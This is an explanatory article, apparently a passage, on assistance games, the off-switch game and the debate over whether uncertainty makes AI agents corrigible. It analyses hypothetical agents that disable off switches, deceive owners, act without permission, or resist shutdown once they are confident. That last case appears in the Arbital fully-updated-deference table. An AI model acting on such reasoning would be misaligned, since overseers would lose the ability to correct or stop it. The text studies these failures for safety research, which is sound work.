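# Corrigibility and changing human preferences in assistance games

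## How an assistance game makes an agent learn what its principal wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system (the agent) that works for a person (the principal) without knowing at the start what the person wants. Both receive the same reward, but only the principal knows what earns it, so the agent has to learn this from what the principal does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the model its standard form and its other name in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016). They offered it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

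Much of the interest in these games comes from a safety property called corrigibility, roughly an agent's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. An agent that is certain of its goal has little use for correction, but uncertainty may give it a reason to accept correction. The off-switch game is a small model that makes this reason precise. However, the standard assistance game assumes that the principal has a single goal that never changes, while people's goals do change.

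### Rewards, and working backwards from behaviour

A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by someone's preferences. It is usually part of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made over time. At each step the world is in some state, the decision-maker picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function scores each step. A solution is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score, usually with later scores counting somewhat less.

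All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward function, which people are bad at doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again indefinitely.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms observe someone's behaviour, assume that it is optimal or nearly so, and infer which reward function would explain it. As a solution to alignment, IRL has two defects. First, a robot that watches its owner in the morning and adopts the reward function it infers will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting the person what the person wants, and letting it learn what that is. The second defect, which is harder to fix, is that IRL treats the person as an expert who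 acts as if the robot were not watching. An expert efficiently making one cup of coffee doesn't show the robot other things it needs to learn, such as where the spare beans are and what to do when the pot has stood on the heat too long.

### The definition

The assistance game deals with both defects by making the person a player. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, a game consists of:

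- a set of world states S;
- two sets of actions, one for the principal and one for the agent;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters θ, where θ is the hidden quantity that fixes which reward function the principal has;
- a reward function R, which turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number;
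- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ together;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, and so know which goals are likely, but only the principal sees θ. At every later step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, R evaluated at the true θ.

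The shared reward drives the agent to learn. Its reward depends on the principal's θ, so it does better when it knows more about θ, and designers don't need to add a bonus for gathering information. The principal also does better when the agent knows more, for the same reason. The definition also assumes that people know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that this assumption fails when people are still finding out.

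### Tea or coffee

Suppose a principal wants either tea or coffee, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent's belief, its probability distribution over the possible values of θ, starts at 0.5 for each. The principal reaches for the right tin 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, so a reach for coffee is four times as likely when the principal wants coffee as when they want tea. When the agent sees the principal reach for coffee, Bayes' rule moves the odds on coffee from 1:1 to 4:1, a belief of 0.80. A second reach for coffee raises the odds to 16:1, a belief of 0.94, and a third raises them to 64:1, a belief of 0.985.

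The 80% is a simple instance of the standard model of human choice in this field, the noisily rational or Boltzmann model. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the value of the action to the principal (what it earns now plus what it leads to) and β measures how reliably the principal picks the better option. At β = 0 the principal chooses at random and the agent learns nothing from watching. As β grows, the principal settles on the best action every time. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, choosing correctly 80% of the time corresponds to β = ln 4, about 1.39. (Some authors divide by β instead, which makes a large β mean a *less* reliable person.)

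In this model, the principal makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the right drink were worth 2 instead of 1, the principal would choose it 94% of the time with the same β. The model also lets the agent discount an odd choice as a slip. Allowing for some slips helps even when the principal is trying to teach. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent did best when it assumed an intermediate level of reliability. An agent that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many goals that would have produced the same path.

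### Why a belief is enough

In principle, each player's best move could depend on everything that has happened so far and on how the other player interprets it. The known methods for solving general problems in which several decision-makers cooperate while holding different information take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier to solve because the principal's only private information is the value of θ, observed at the start.

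Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. The coordinator tells the agent what to do and gives the principal a rule of the form "if you want tea do this, if you want coffee do that". The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, which has a single decision-maker and a hidden state. Here the hidden state is the world state paired with θ. Every pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator policy with the same expected reward. So some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ.

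In the tea-drinker example, after five reaches for coffee and two for tea, in any order, the odds are 4³ to 1 and the belief is 0.985, the same as after three reaches for coffee and none for tea. The agent can therefore discard the record of reaches and keep only the belief.

The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator must choose among all possible rules for the principal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) tested the reduction on a cooking task in which two players assemble a dish and only one of them knows the recipe. With six recipes and three possible actions per player, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options at every step. The standard exact method ran out of memory at four recipes. The paper's method computes the principal's best response directly instead of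 searching over rules, and it solved six recipes in about a third of a second.

This simple formulation assumes that the principal's preferences never change, and most of the problems that changing preferences cause in assistance games come from that assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Θ as a set of *static* reward parameters. The game draws θ once, together with the first state, and never draws it again. In Malik and colleagues' version, the transition probabilities include a factor that equals 1 if θ is the same at the next step and 0 if it differs, so a change of goal has probability zero no matter what the agent observes. The agent can revise its belief about θ, but every hypothesis it considers is that the person has wanted the same thing all along, whether coffee or tea. It has no hypothesis for a principal who preferred coffee in March and tea in June. The agent therefore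 gives a reach for the coffee tin last year exactly as much weight as one this morning.

### Why the principal teaches

If the principal ignores the agent and does what would be best if it were acting alone, the agent's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this pair of policies is not optimal in general, using an example in which the principal and agent make paperclips and staples. The principal makes two items, then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the agent initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent can learn nothing more after the principal's single move, so it acts on its average estimate of θ.

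A principal with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a principal working alone makes two staples. If it does this with the agent watching, the agent infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the principal makes one of each, the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. The principal gives up 0.02 on its own work and gains 4.1 from the agent's. Counting both players' output, the two choices are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51 or, by symmetry, when 92θ = 51. The principal should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A principal who ignored the agent would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

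Similar behaviour appears in the solutions to the cooking task without being built in. A principal who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need. If the principal wants the sandwich, they do nothing for a turn. This would waste a move if they were cooking alone, but here the agent can infer from it that they do not want soup. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, these pairs made the right dish every time, while the IRL pairs failed up to half the time.

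What an agent learns depends on how it interprets the principal's actions, as well as on the actions themselves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a person and a robot stacking blocks, with two blocks placed and two left. One target needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Placing a block at the side is the only correct move for the first target and one of two correct moves for the second. A robot that reads this move literally, as the act of someone working alone, raises its belief in the first target from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however reliable it takes the person to be. If b started below one third, the updated belief is still below one half, and the robot puts its block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot places its block at the side. In both cases they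 build the second target, even if the person wants the first.

A robot that expects to be taught avoids this problem. It can reason that someone who wanted the second target would have placed the block on top, because even a robot that interprets moves literally would understand that. A block at the side must therefore mean the first target. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in a special class of games, where each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person.

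These results describe pairs of policies that fit each other. The optimal pair is the best the principal and agent could do if they agreed on their strategies before the principal saw θ, but real people make no such agreement with their software. In the cooking task, success fell to about 70% when the simulated principal did not teach, and to about 40% when it also chose noisily. Malik and colleagues ran only a pilot study, which they call very preliminary, on whether real people teach in the way the solutions require. Its findings were encouraging.

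### Corrigibility and three things it is not

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition of corrigibility, which has at least four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too.

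For the narrower case of a shutdown button, they list five conditions on the agent's goals. The goals should give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button, no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to *cause* it. The agent should build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise do its normal job. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by these five conditions, while Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, studies shutdown alone and sets aside deception, repair and preservation. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their block-stacking robot corrigible in a still narrower sense: the person can steer it to any goal through ordinary moves, whatever it believed at first.

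Soares and colleagues already doubted that uncertainty about the goal would achieve all this. They describe an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction and unsure only of what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake was to make inner satisfaction the goal, and the agent is not uncertain about that.

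Obedience is doing what the latest instruction says, whatever the agent infers about the principal's goal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures it as the probability that a robot follows the order it has just received. A car that hands over the steering because a child has knocked the manual-driving switch is perfectly obedient. Obedience alone does not guarantee that the principal benefits. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves such a guarantee for shutdown only after adding two conditions: the principal must ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and shutting down must do no harm. Without the second condition, an obedient agent could make itself so indispensable that nobody dares give the order.

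An agent defers when it could act on its own estimate of what the principal wants but instead leaves the decision to the principal, by asking or waiting. It can defer without being ordered to.

Tracking means keeping the agent's behaviour in line with the principal's preferences as they change. If θ is fixed, the agent only has to learn it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ differ from round to round and uses a related measure from online learning theory, called tracking regret. Tracking regret is the reward a learner loses compared with the best sequence of actions that switches only a limited number of times.

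An agent can have any one of the four without the others. One machine might make coffee at eight every morning because it estimates that its owner wants it. It ignores a request for tea, never asks what the owner wants, and has not noticed that the owner went off coffee in the spring. But it lets anyone unplug or reset it and reports a faulty off switch, so it is corrigible but has none of the other three. A second machine follows every order exactly, but it has falsely told its owner that the tea has run out, so the owner always orders coffee. When no order covers a choice, it decides without asking. It has only obedience, since deceiving the owner rules out corrigibility.

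A machine that only defers looks odder. It is 98.5% sure that its owner wants coffee, but it still sets out both tins each morning and lets the owner choose. It does this even after being told "just make me one", and it has not detected that the owner got tired of choosing months ago. It also keeps its power switch behind a locked panel.

The machine that only tracks its owner's preferences would probably get the best reviews. When the owner switches from coffee to tea, it notices within days and starts brewing tea. But it ignores orders, never asks questions, and has disabled its off switch because the owner's mornings go better with it running. Carey and Everitt describe a similar chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really values.

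## Why uncertainty about the goal gives an agent reason to accept correction

An agent could learn its principal's goal very well and still refuse to let the principal stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this possibility with an assistance game cut down to one decision about one action. U is what the action is worth to the principal. The principal knows U, and the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and can:

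- act, which earns U (this covers every way of bypassing the principal, including disabling the off switch);
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the principal either lets it go ahead, earning U, or switches the agent off, earning 0.

Both players receive the same payoff. Waiting counts as deference because nobody has ordered the agent to ask, but the game doesn't distinguish this from leaving the off switch in working order. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, but gives the agent separate moves for blocking a shutdown and causing one.

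Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself give an agent reason to accept correction. If an agent in an ordinary MDP is unsure of its reward function and cannot learn more about it, it behaves exactly as if the reward were its average. If it thinks an action is worth 2 on average, it expects to lose 2 when someone presses the off switch, so it has a reason to prevent the press. In the off-switch game, the agent instead treats the press as evidence that the action was bad.

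### What deferring is worth

Call the principal rational if they let the action go ahead whenever U is at least 0 and stop it otherwise. Acting earns E[U], where E means the average over the agent's belief, and switching off earns 0. Deferring earns U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. That is max(U, 0), so on average deferring earns E[max(U, 0)]. Its advantage over the agent's best alternative is

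Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the better of the two alternatives, E[U] and 0.

Deferring is better than acting by the expected harm that a veto would prevent, and better than switching off by the expected benefit that an approval would allow. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, so it is strictly positive whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

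Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| The agent's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational principal | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The agent expects the action to do good but still prefers to ask, because Δ is 4, the expected harm (0.4 × 10) that a veto prevents.

High confidence that an action is good reduces the advantage of asking first but doesn't eliminate it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking without asking has an expected value of 10, while asking first has an expected value of 18 (a 60% chance of approval times an average value of 30 when approved). If the range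 is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 for booking without asking and 40.5 for asking first.

### A principal who makes mistakes

Suppose the principal makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and contributes 6(1 − e) to the average, while a bad one goes ahead with probability e and contributes −4e. Deferring is therefore worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only when e is below 0.4.

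When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent should defer as long as the principal errs less often than the agent would. An agent that is 90% sure that an action is right should defer only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time.

In the second hotel example, the margin is much smaller. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, where e is the error rate, so booking without asking is better if e is above about 1.2%. Neth points out that a noisy channel that sometimes turns a "yes" into a "no" has the same effect as errors by the principal.

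Vetoing a good action and approving a bad one can reduce the value of deferring by different amounts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the principal's reliability in each case. If the principal vetoes good actions at rate v and approves bad ones at rate f, deferring in the worked example is worth 6(1 − v) − 4f.

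If the principal approves everything (v = 0, f = 1), deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. Wrong approvals alone therefore never give the agent a reason to bypass its principal, because they only allow actions the agent would have taken anyway. Wrong vetoes can give it a reason, because they block good actions. If there are no wrong approvals, the agent does better to act once the principal vetoes more than two thirds of good actions.

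The size of the stakes also matters if the principal is noisily rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a principal as allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so a larger β here means a less reliable person. With β = 10 and the same 60:40 belief, if the action is worth +10 or −10, the principal errs 27% of the time. The agent should still defer, because deferring has an expected value of 3.3 and acting has 2. If the action is worth +1 or −1, the same principal errs 47.5% of the time, and the agent should act without asking, because acting has an expected value of 0.2 and deferring has 0.125.

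If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring splits into two terms:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the principal lets an action of value U go ahead, and π′ is its slope, so E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the principal's choice responds to the action's value. C is the event that the principal overrides what the agent would have done alone. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overrides came at random. The agent defers when its uncertainty, multiplied by the principal's responsiveness, is greater than that loss.

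In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

### Where the proof uses its premises

The derivation relies on four premises.

- The agent wants only what the principal wants. The proof uses this when it puts the same U into the agent's payoff and the principal's choice. Suppose the agent also gets a private bonus B whenever it carries out the action. Acting is then worth 2 + B to the agent, and deferring 6 + 0.6B. Once B is above 10, the agent prefers to act, because it now gains even from the bad action and a veto can only cost it something.
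- Asking is free. The proof uses this when it gives an approved proposal the same payoff as acting without permission. In the worked example, a cost of more than 4 per question would make the agent act.
- The principal's choice is informative. The proof uses this when it replaces the result of that choice with max(U, 0). If the principal approved at random with probability p, deferring would be worth p · E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. With a coin toss it is worth 1 in the example.
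- The agent is uncertain whether the action is good. Only the strict part of the result needs this. If the agent is sure that U is 10, acting and deferring are both worth 10 when the principal is rational, and Δ is 0. A prior that wrongly rules out harm has the same effect.

In the last case the agent has no reason to disable the switch or to keep it. Any chance of a wrong veto gives it a reason to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of U finds waiting optimal only if the principal is rational. They think this is sometimes the right result, as with a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and they argue that it should not give the child a way to turn it off.

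Neth adds premises about how the agent reasons. The argument for deferring resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should allow for the possibility that it will fail to update exactly.

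These objections are weak against the off-switch game when the principal is rational. Deferring is then at least as good as acting whatever the value of U, not only on average, so even a very cautious agent would defer. The agent also doesn't have to update anything, because the principal makes the decision. The objections are stronger when answers can be misleading, or when the agent hears the answer and then decides for itself.

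The proof also assumes that U is the same before and after the question. Neth notes that a proposal might change what the principal wants, but sets that possibility aside.

Factors other than uncertainty can also lead an agent to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, the agent defers because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what the person wants.

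### When the agent knows something the principal doesn't

Assuming that the principal knows U is reasonable if U is purely a matter of taste, but less so if U also depends on facts that the agent has checked and the principal hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the three options and the shared payoff, but gives each player a private observation of the world. In some of these games, the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff has the agent bypass a perfectly rational principal, even though the agent has exactly the right goal.

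One of their examples is about deleting files. The principal's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the principal knows which. The agent has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
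|---|---|---|
| Principal has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Principal has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the principal learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the principal refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so the principal agrees. So the code runs only when the version is 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

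The principal and agent do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The principal's answers stay the same, but legacy code also runs on version 1.0, where the principal would have refused it. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

The agent acts without permission half the time, and in half of those cases it runs code that a fully informed principal would have stopped. By construction, this behaviour serves the principal's interest on average. But a principal who catches the agent running code unasked can't tell from that alone whether it has the right goal. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so the highest-scoring behaviour may not be what they want. Nayebi claims to secure exact corrigibility in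 a single round of this game by giving deference and other safety goals strict priority over the task, an approach that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty.

If the agent knows nothing relevant that the principal doesn't, as in the original off-switch game, then in at least one optimal pair of policies the agent always defers. If the principal knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, then in at least one optimal pair the agent never defers. Both results hold even when neither player knows the full situation.

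Between the extremes, giving the principal more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant of the file example, there are three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two kinds of code. When the principal sees only the first digit of the version, the agent does best by asking about both kinds, for an expected payoff of 1. When the principal sees the full number, the agent does best by running one kind without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. The full number lets the pair avoid the single worst outcome and run the code in every other case, but only if the agent asks about just one kind.

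Keeping the agent ignorant can also make it consult its user less often. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs should ask its user when there are few or some. If its sensor can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few.

### What communication repairs

In the file example, if the agent can say "legacy" or "modern" before anyone acts, it can always defer, and the principal approves exactly the code that works. The expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the best possible. More generally, if the agent can transmit everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers.

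If the principal instead tells the agent which version the computer runs, the expected payoff is again 2, but the agent now has all the information and doesn't need to ask. Both conversations are equally good for the principal's files, but the principal stays in charge of the decision only in the first.

More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can reduce deference when the channel is too narrow to carry everything. Garber and colleagues argue that giving an agent one extra message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. With the extra message, the agent can explain itself in a few difficult cases and act alone in the rest. In their printed example, always deferring ties with the strategy they call optimal. Their claim still holds, because raising one of the example's payoffs by half breaks the tie in favour of that strategy.

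They also find that taking a channel away from the *principal* can make the agent defer less. But in the example that proves this, the agent switches itself off when it doesn't defer. This loses some value, but it shows that deferring less in these results does not always mean avoiding shutdown.

All of this assumes that the principal draws the right conclusion from the agent's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a principal who acts as if that decision carried no information. The surprising effects of information on deference remain, and giving this principal more information can now also lower the payoff. In one example, the expected payoff is 1/3 when the principal fully sees their side of the situation and 1/2 when they see only part of it. An agent with exactly the right goal could then have a reason to keep its principal less informed, which is in tension with the requirement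 that a corrigible agent not deceive or manipulate.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where asking doesn't help because the human operator infers nothing from the question. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which makes the grab worth −840. On a sound shelf it would be worth +430. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If the robot asked, she would tell it to go ahead. Asking also lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack is likely to come down.

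If the robot and the operator both take a question to mean "I have found a hazard", the operator stops the robot and the loss is 100 instead of 840. But the failure also arises because Tong's robot can only proceed or ask. If it could also switch itself off, as the robot in the off-switch game can, it could avoid the accident with no loss and without the operator knowing about the bracket.

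## Why that reason weakens as the agent learns

An agent in the off-switch game gains from asking because it might be wrong about what the principal wants. As it learns more about the principal, it becomes less likely to be wrong, so it gains less from asking.

In the tea and coffee example, suppose the agent can get a reliable answer by asking before it brews. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, asking is worth the probability that the agent would have guessed wrong. This is 0.5 at the start, 0.2 after one reach for coffee, 0.06 after two and 0.015 after three. If each interruption reduces the principal's utility by 0.05, the agent should still ask after the second reach but not after the third. It is playing the assistance game correctly when it stops asking, even though there is still a 1.5% chance that the principal wants tea.

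This hardly matters for hot drinks, but critics of assistance games argue that the same process would remove a much more capable agent's reason to let people shut it down.

### The argument from fully updated deference

The critics' argument gets its name from Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles. An agent is fully updated when it has learned everything about its goal that it can usefully learn. The argument runs as follows:

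1. The agent defers only because the principal knows something about the goal that the agent doesn't.
2. The agent can learn this by watching and questioning the principal, until there is nothing left to learn or learning more costs more than it is worth.
3. From then on, the agent expects to do best by acting on its own estimate, and being shut down would only prevent that.
4. A capable agent can foresee all of this. It therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down *now*, so that it can finish learning and then act.

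The last step makes the problem more serious, because the agent might resist shutdown while it is still very uncertain.

Arbital illustrates this with an agent that considers three possible goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely. No single outcome is good for all three. The agent starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the goal must be U₂ or U₃. Suppose that the agent could score 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, that splitting its efforts would score 50, and that the programmers would score 60 without it. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Its options are then:

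| The agent's choice | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Split its efforts between U₂ and U₃ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to the programmers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the last row, the agent would shut down, even though the programmers are much less capable than it is. More uncertainty would strengthen the case for shutting down. If the agent had to split its efforts equally between a thousand goals, it would score only 0.1, and the programmers could easily do better. With the last row, the programmers lose this advantage, because staying on would be worth 80 even if the agent expected to identify the right goal only 80% of the time.

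This does not contradict the single-decision result that deferring to a rational principal is never worse than acting, because the programmers in the table are not rational in that sense. Staying on is better than shutting down under both of the remaining goals, so a rational principal who understood the agent's plan would not press the button. The agent must therefore conclude that programmers who press it are making a mistake. But they may have a good reason to press it, which is that *none* of the three goals is right. The agent gives this possibility a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

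According to Arbital, designers can't avoid the problem by making the agent believe that it can't find out which goal is right, because this would also remove its reason to defer. The agent defers because it expects the programmers to behave differently depending on which goal is right, and it can learn the goal from that difference. If their behaviour didn't depend on the goal, the agent would have no reason to leave the decision to them.

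### Is the final estimate right?

Suppose the agent reaches an estimate T of what people want, and V is what they actually want. If T matches V, the agent's refusal to be shut down does no harm, since it will do what people want anyway. Arbital accepts this, and adds that a method that reliably made T match V would reduce the whole problem of alignment to building an agent that used it. If T is far from V, the agent has the same reasons to resist as one given the wrong goal at the start. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its learning rule, because a new rule would lead it to a different goal.

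Defenders of assistance games think the first case is achievable and the second results from bad design. The clearest exchange on this is in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post with replies from both sides. Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replies for the defenders, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for the critics.

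Russell first argues that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it. If the agent isn't certain that the principal would allow this, for example because the agent is blocking the train tracks while it watches, it should ask. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. I think this argument works as long as the agent believes that the principal can judge whether it should stay on. It doesn't help in the case shown in the table above, where the agent is sure that staying on is better and would treat a refusal as an error.

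Russell's second point is that an agent that starts with a broad prior and updates it by Bayes' rule should never be both completely certain and completely wrong. The post imagines an agent that is bound to fill the universe with paperclips and wants to know only which colour people like best. When its programmers try to shut it down, it asks them for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips. Russell objects that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to every goal except paperclips in one of three colours. An agent with a broad prior will act cautiously and ask permission while it is learning.

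Yudkowsky replies that the agent can stop exploring while it is still uncertain. It does so when it doesn't expect to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, and it then acts on its average estimate. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write down, this average will be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

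They also disagree about small errors. Russell argues that if the learned goal differs from the true one by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the best possible result, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Whether this holds depends on what the 0.1% measures. If the two reward functions differ by at most 0.1% of the full scale on every outcome, maximizing the wrong one loses at most 0.2% of the scale. But if the learned goal leaves out one in a thousand of the things people care about, there is no such guarantee, because the agent might completely sacrifice the missing thing, which could be something as important as breathable air.

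Russell makes a stronger argument when he says that a method for finding human values is progress even if it isn't yet a complete solution. He compares it to writing down an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he says this is progress towards what he calls a sovereign, an agent that never needs to be stopped, and not towards an agent that people can stop. If the designers left out a line of code, the agent would not let them add it later.

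The main rejoinder to the claim that an agent which knows the goal needs no correction is that people want corrigibility in case the agent is confidently wrong, which is exactly when corrigibility based on the agent's own uncertainty disappears. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky depends on whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected. Russell's replies make sense if it couldn't, and Yudkowsky's make sense if it could.

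People's views on that partly depend on how hard they think it is to give an AI a good goal. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) discusses this for powerful AI in general, without reference to assistance games. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that systems capable of large effects will have to reason about how to bring about outcomes, and that this reasoning is a major danger. But he thinks it is dangerous only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal, and he gives a "non-trivial" probability to its being aimed at a good enough goal without much effort on alignment. Yudkowsky, commenting on Shah's summary of his position, says we should expect an existential catastrophe by default.

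Shah also values methods that raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, even if they don't solve it. Deference based on uncertainty could be one such method. An agent can be much more capable than its principal and still have things to learn from them, just as a doctor who knows far more medicine than a patient still has to ask where it hurts. An agent that can't yet predict what people want, or can't easily avoid being shut down, may accept correction for a long time. The argument from fully updated deference doesn't settle how long, which is an empirical question.

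The argument does show that uncertainty can't make up for a bad prior or a bad learning rule. Arbital suggests that to get around this, the agent would have to believe that its conclusions will be worse than people's even after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that people want to shut it down. Ordinary Bayesian agents instead update on the evidence and trust the result. The closest parallel Arbital offers is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent this situation, but it isn't clear that any would produce an agent that accepts shutdown.

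### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, so an agent that switches itself off gives up only the action it proposed. In a longer game, the agent also gives up everything it could have done later.

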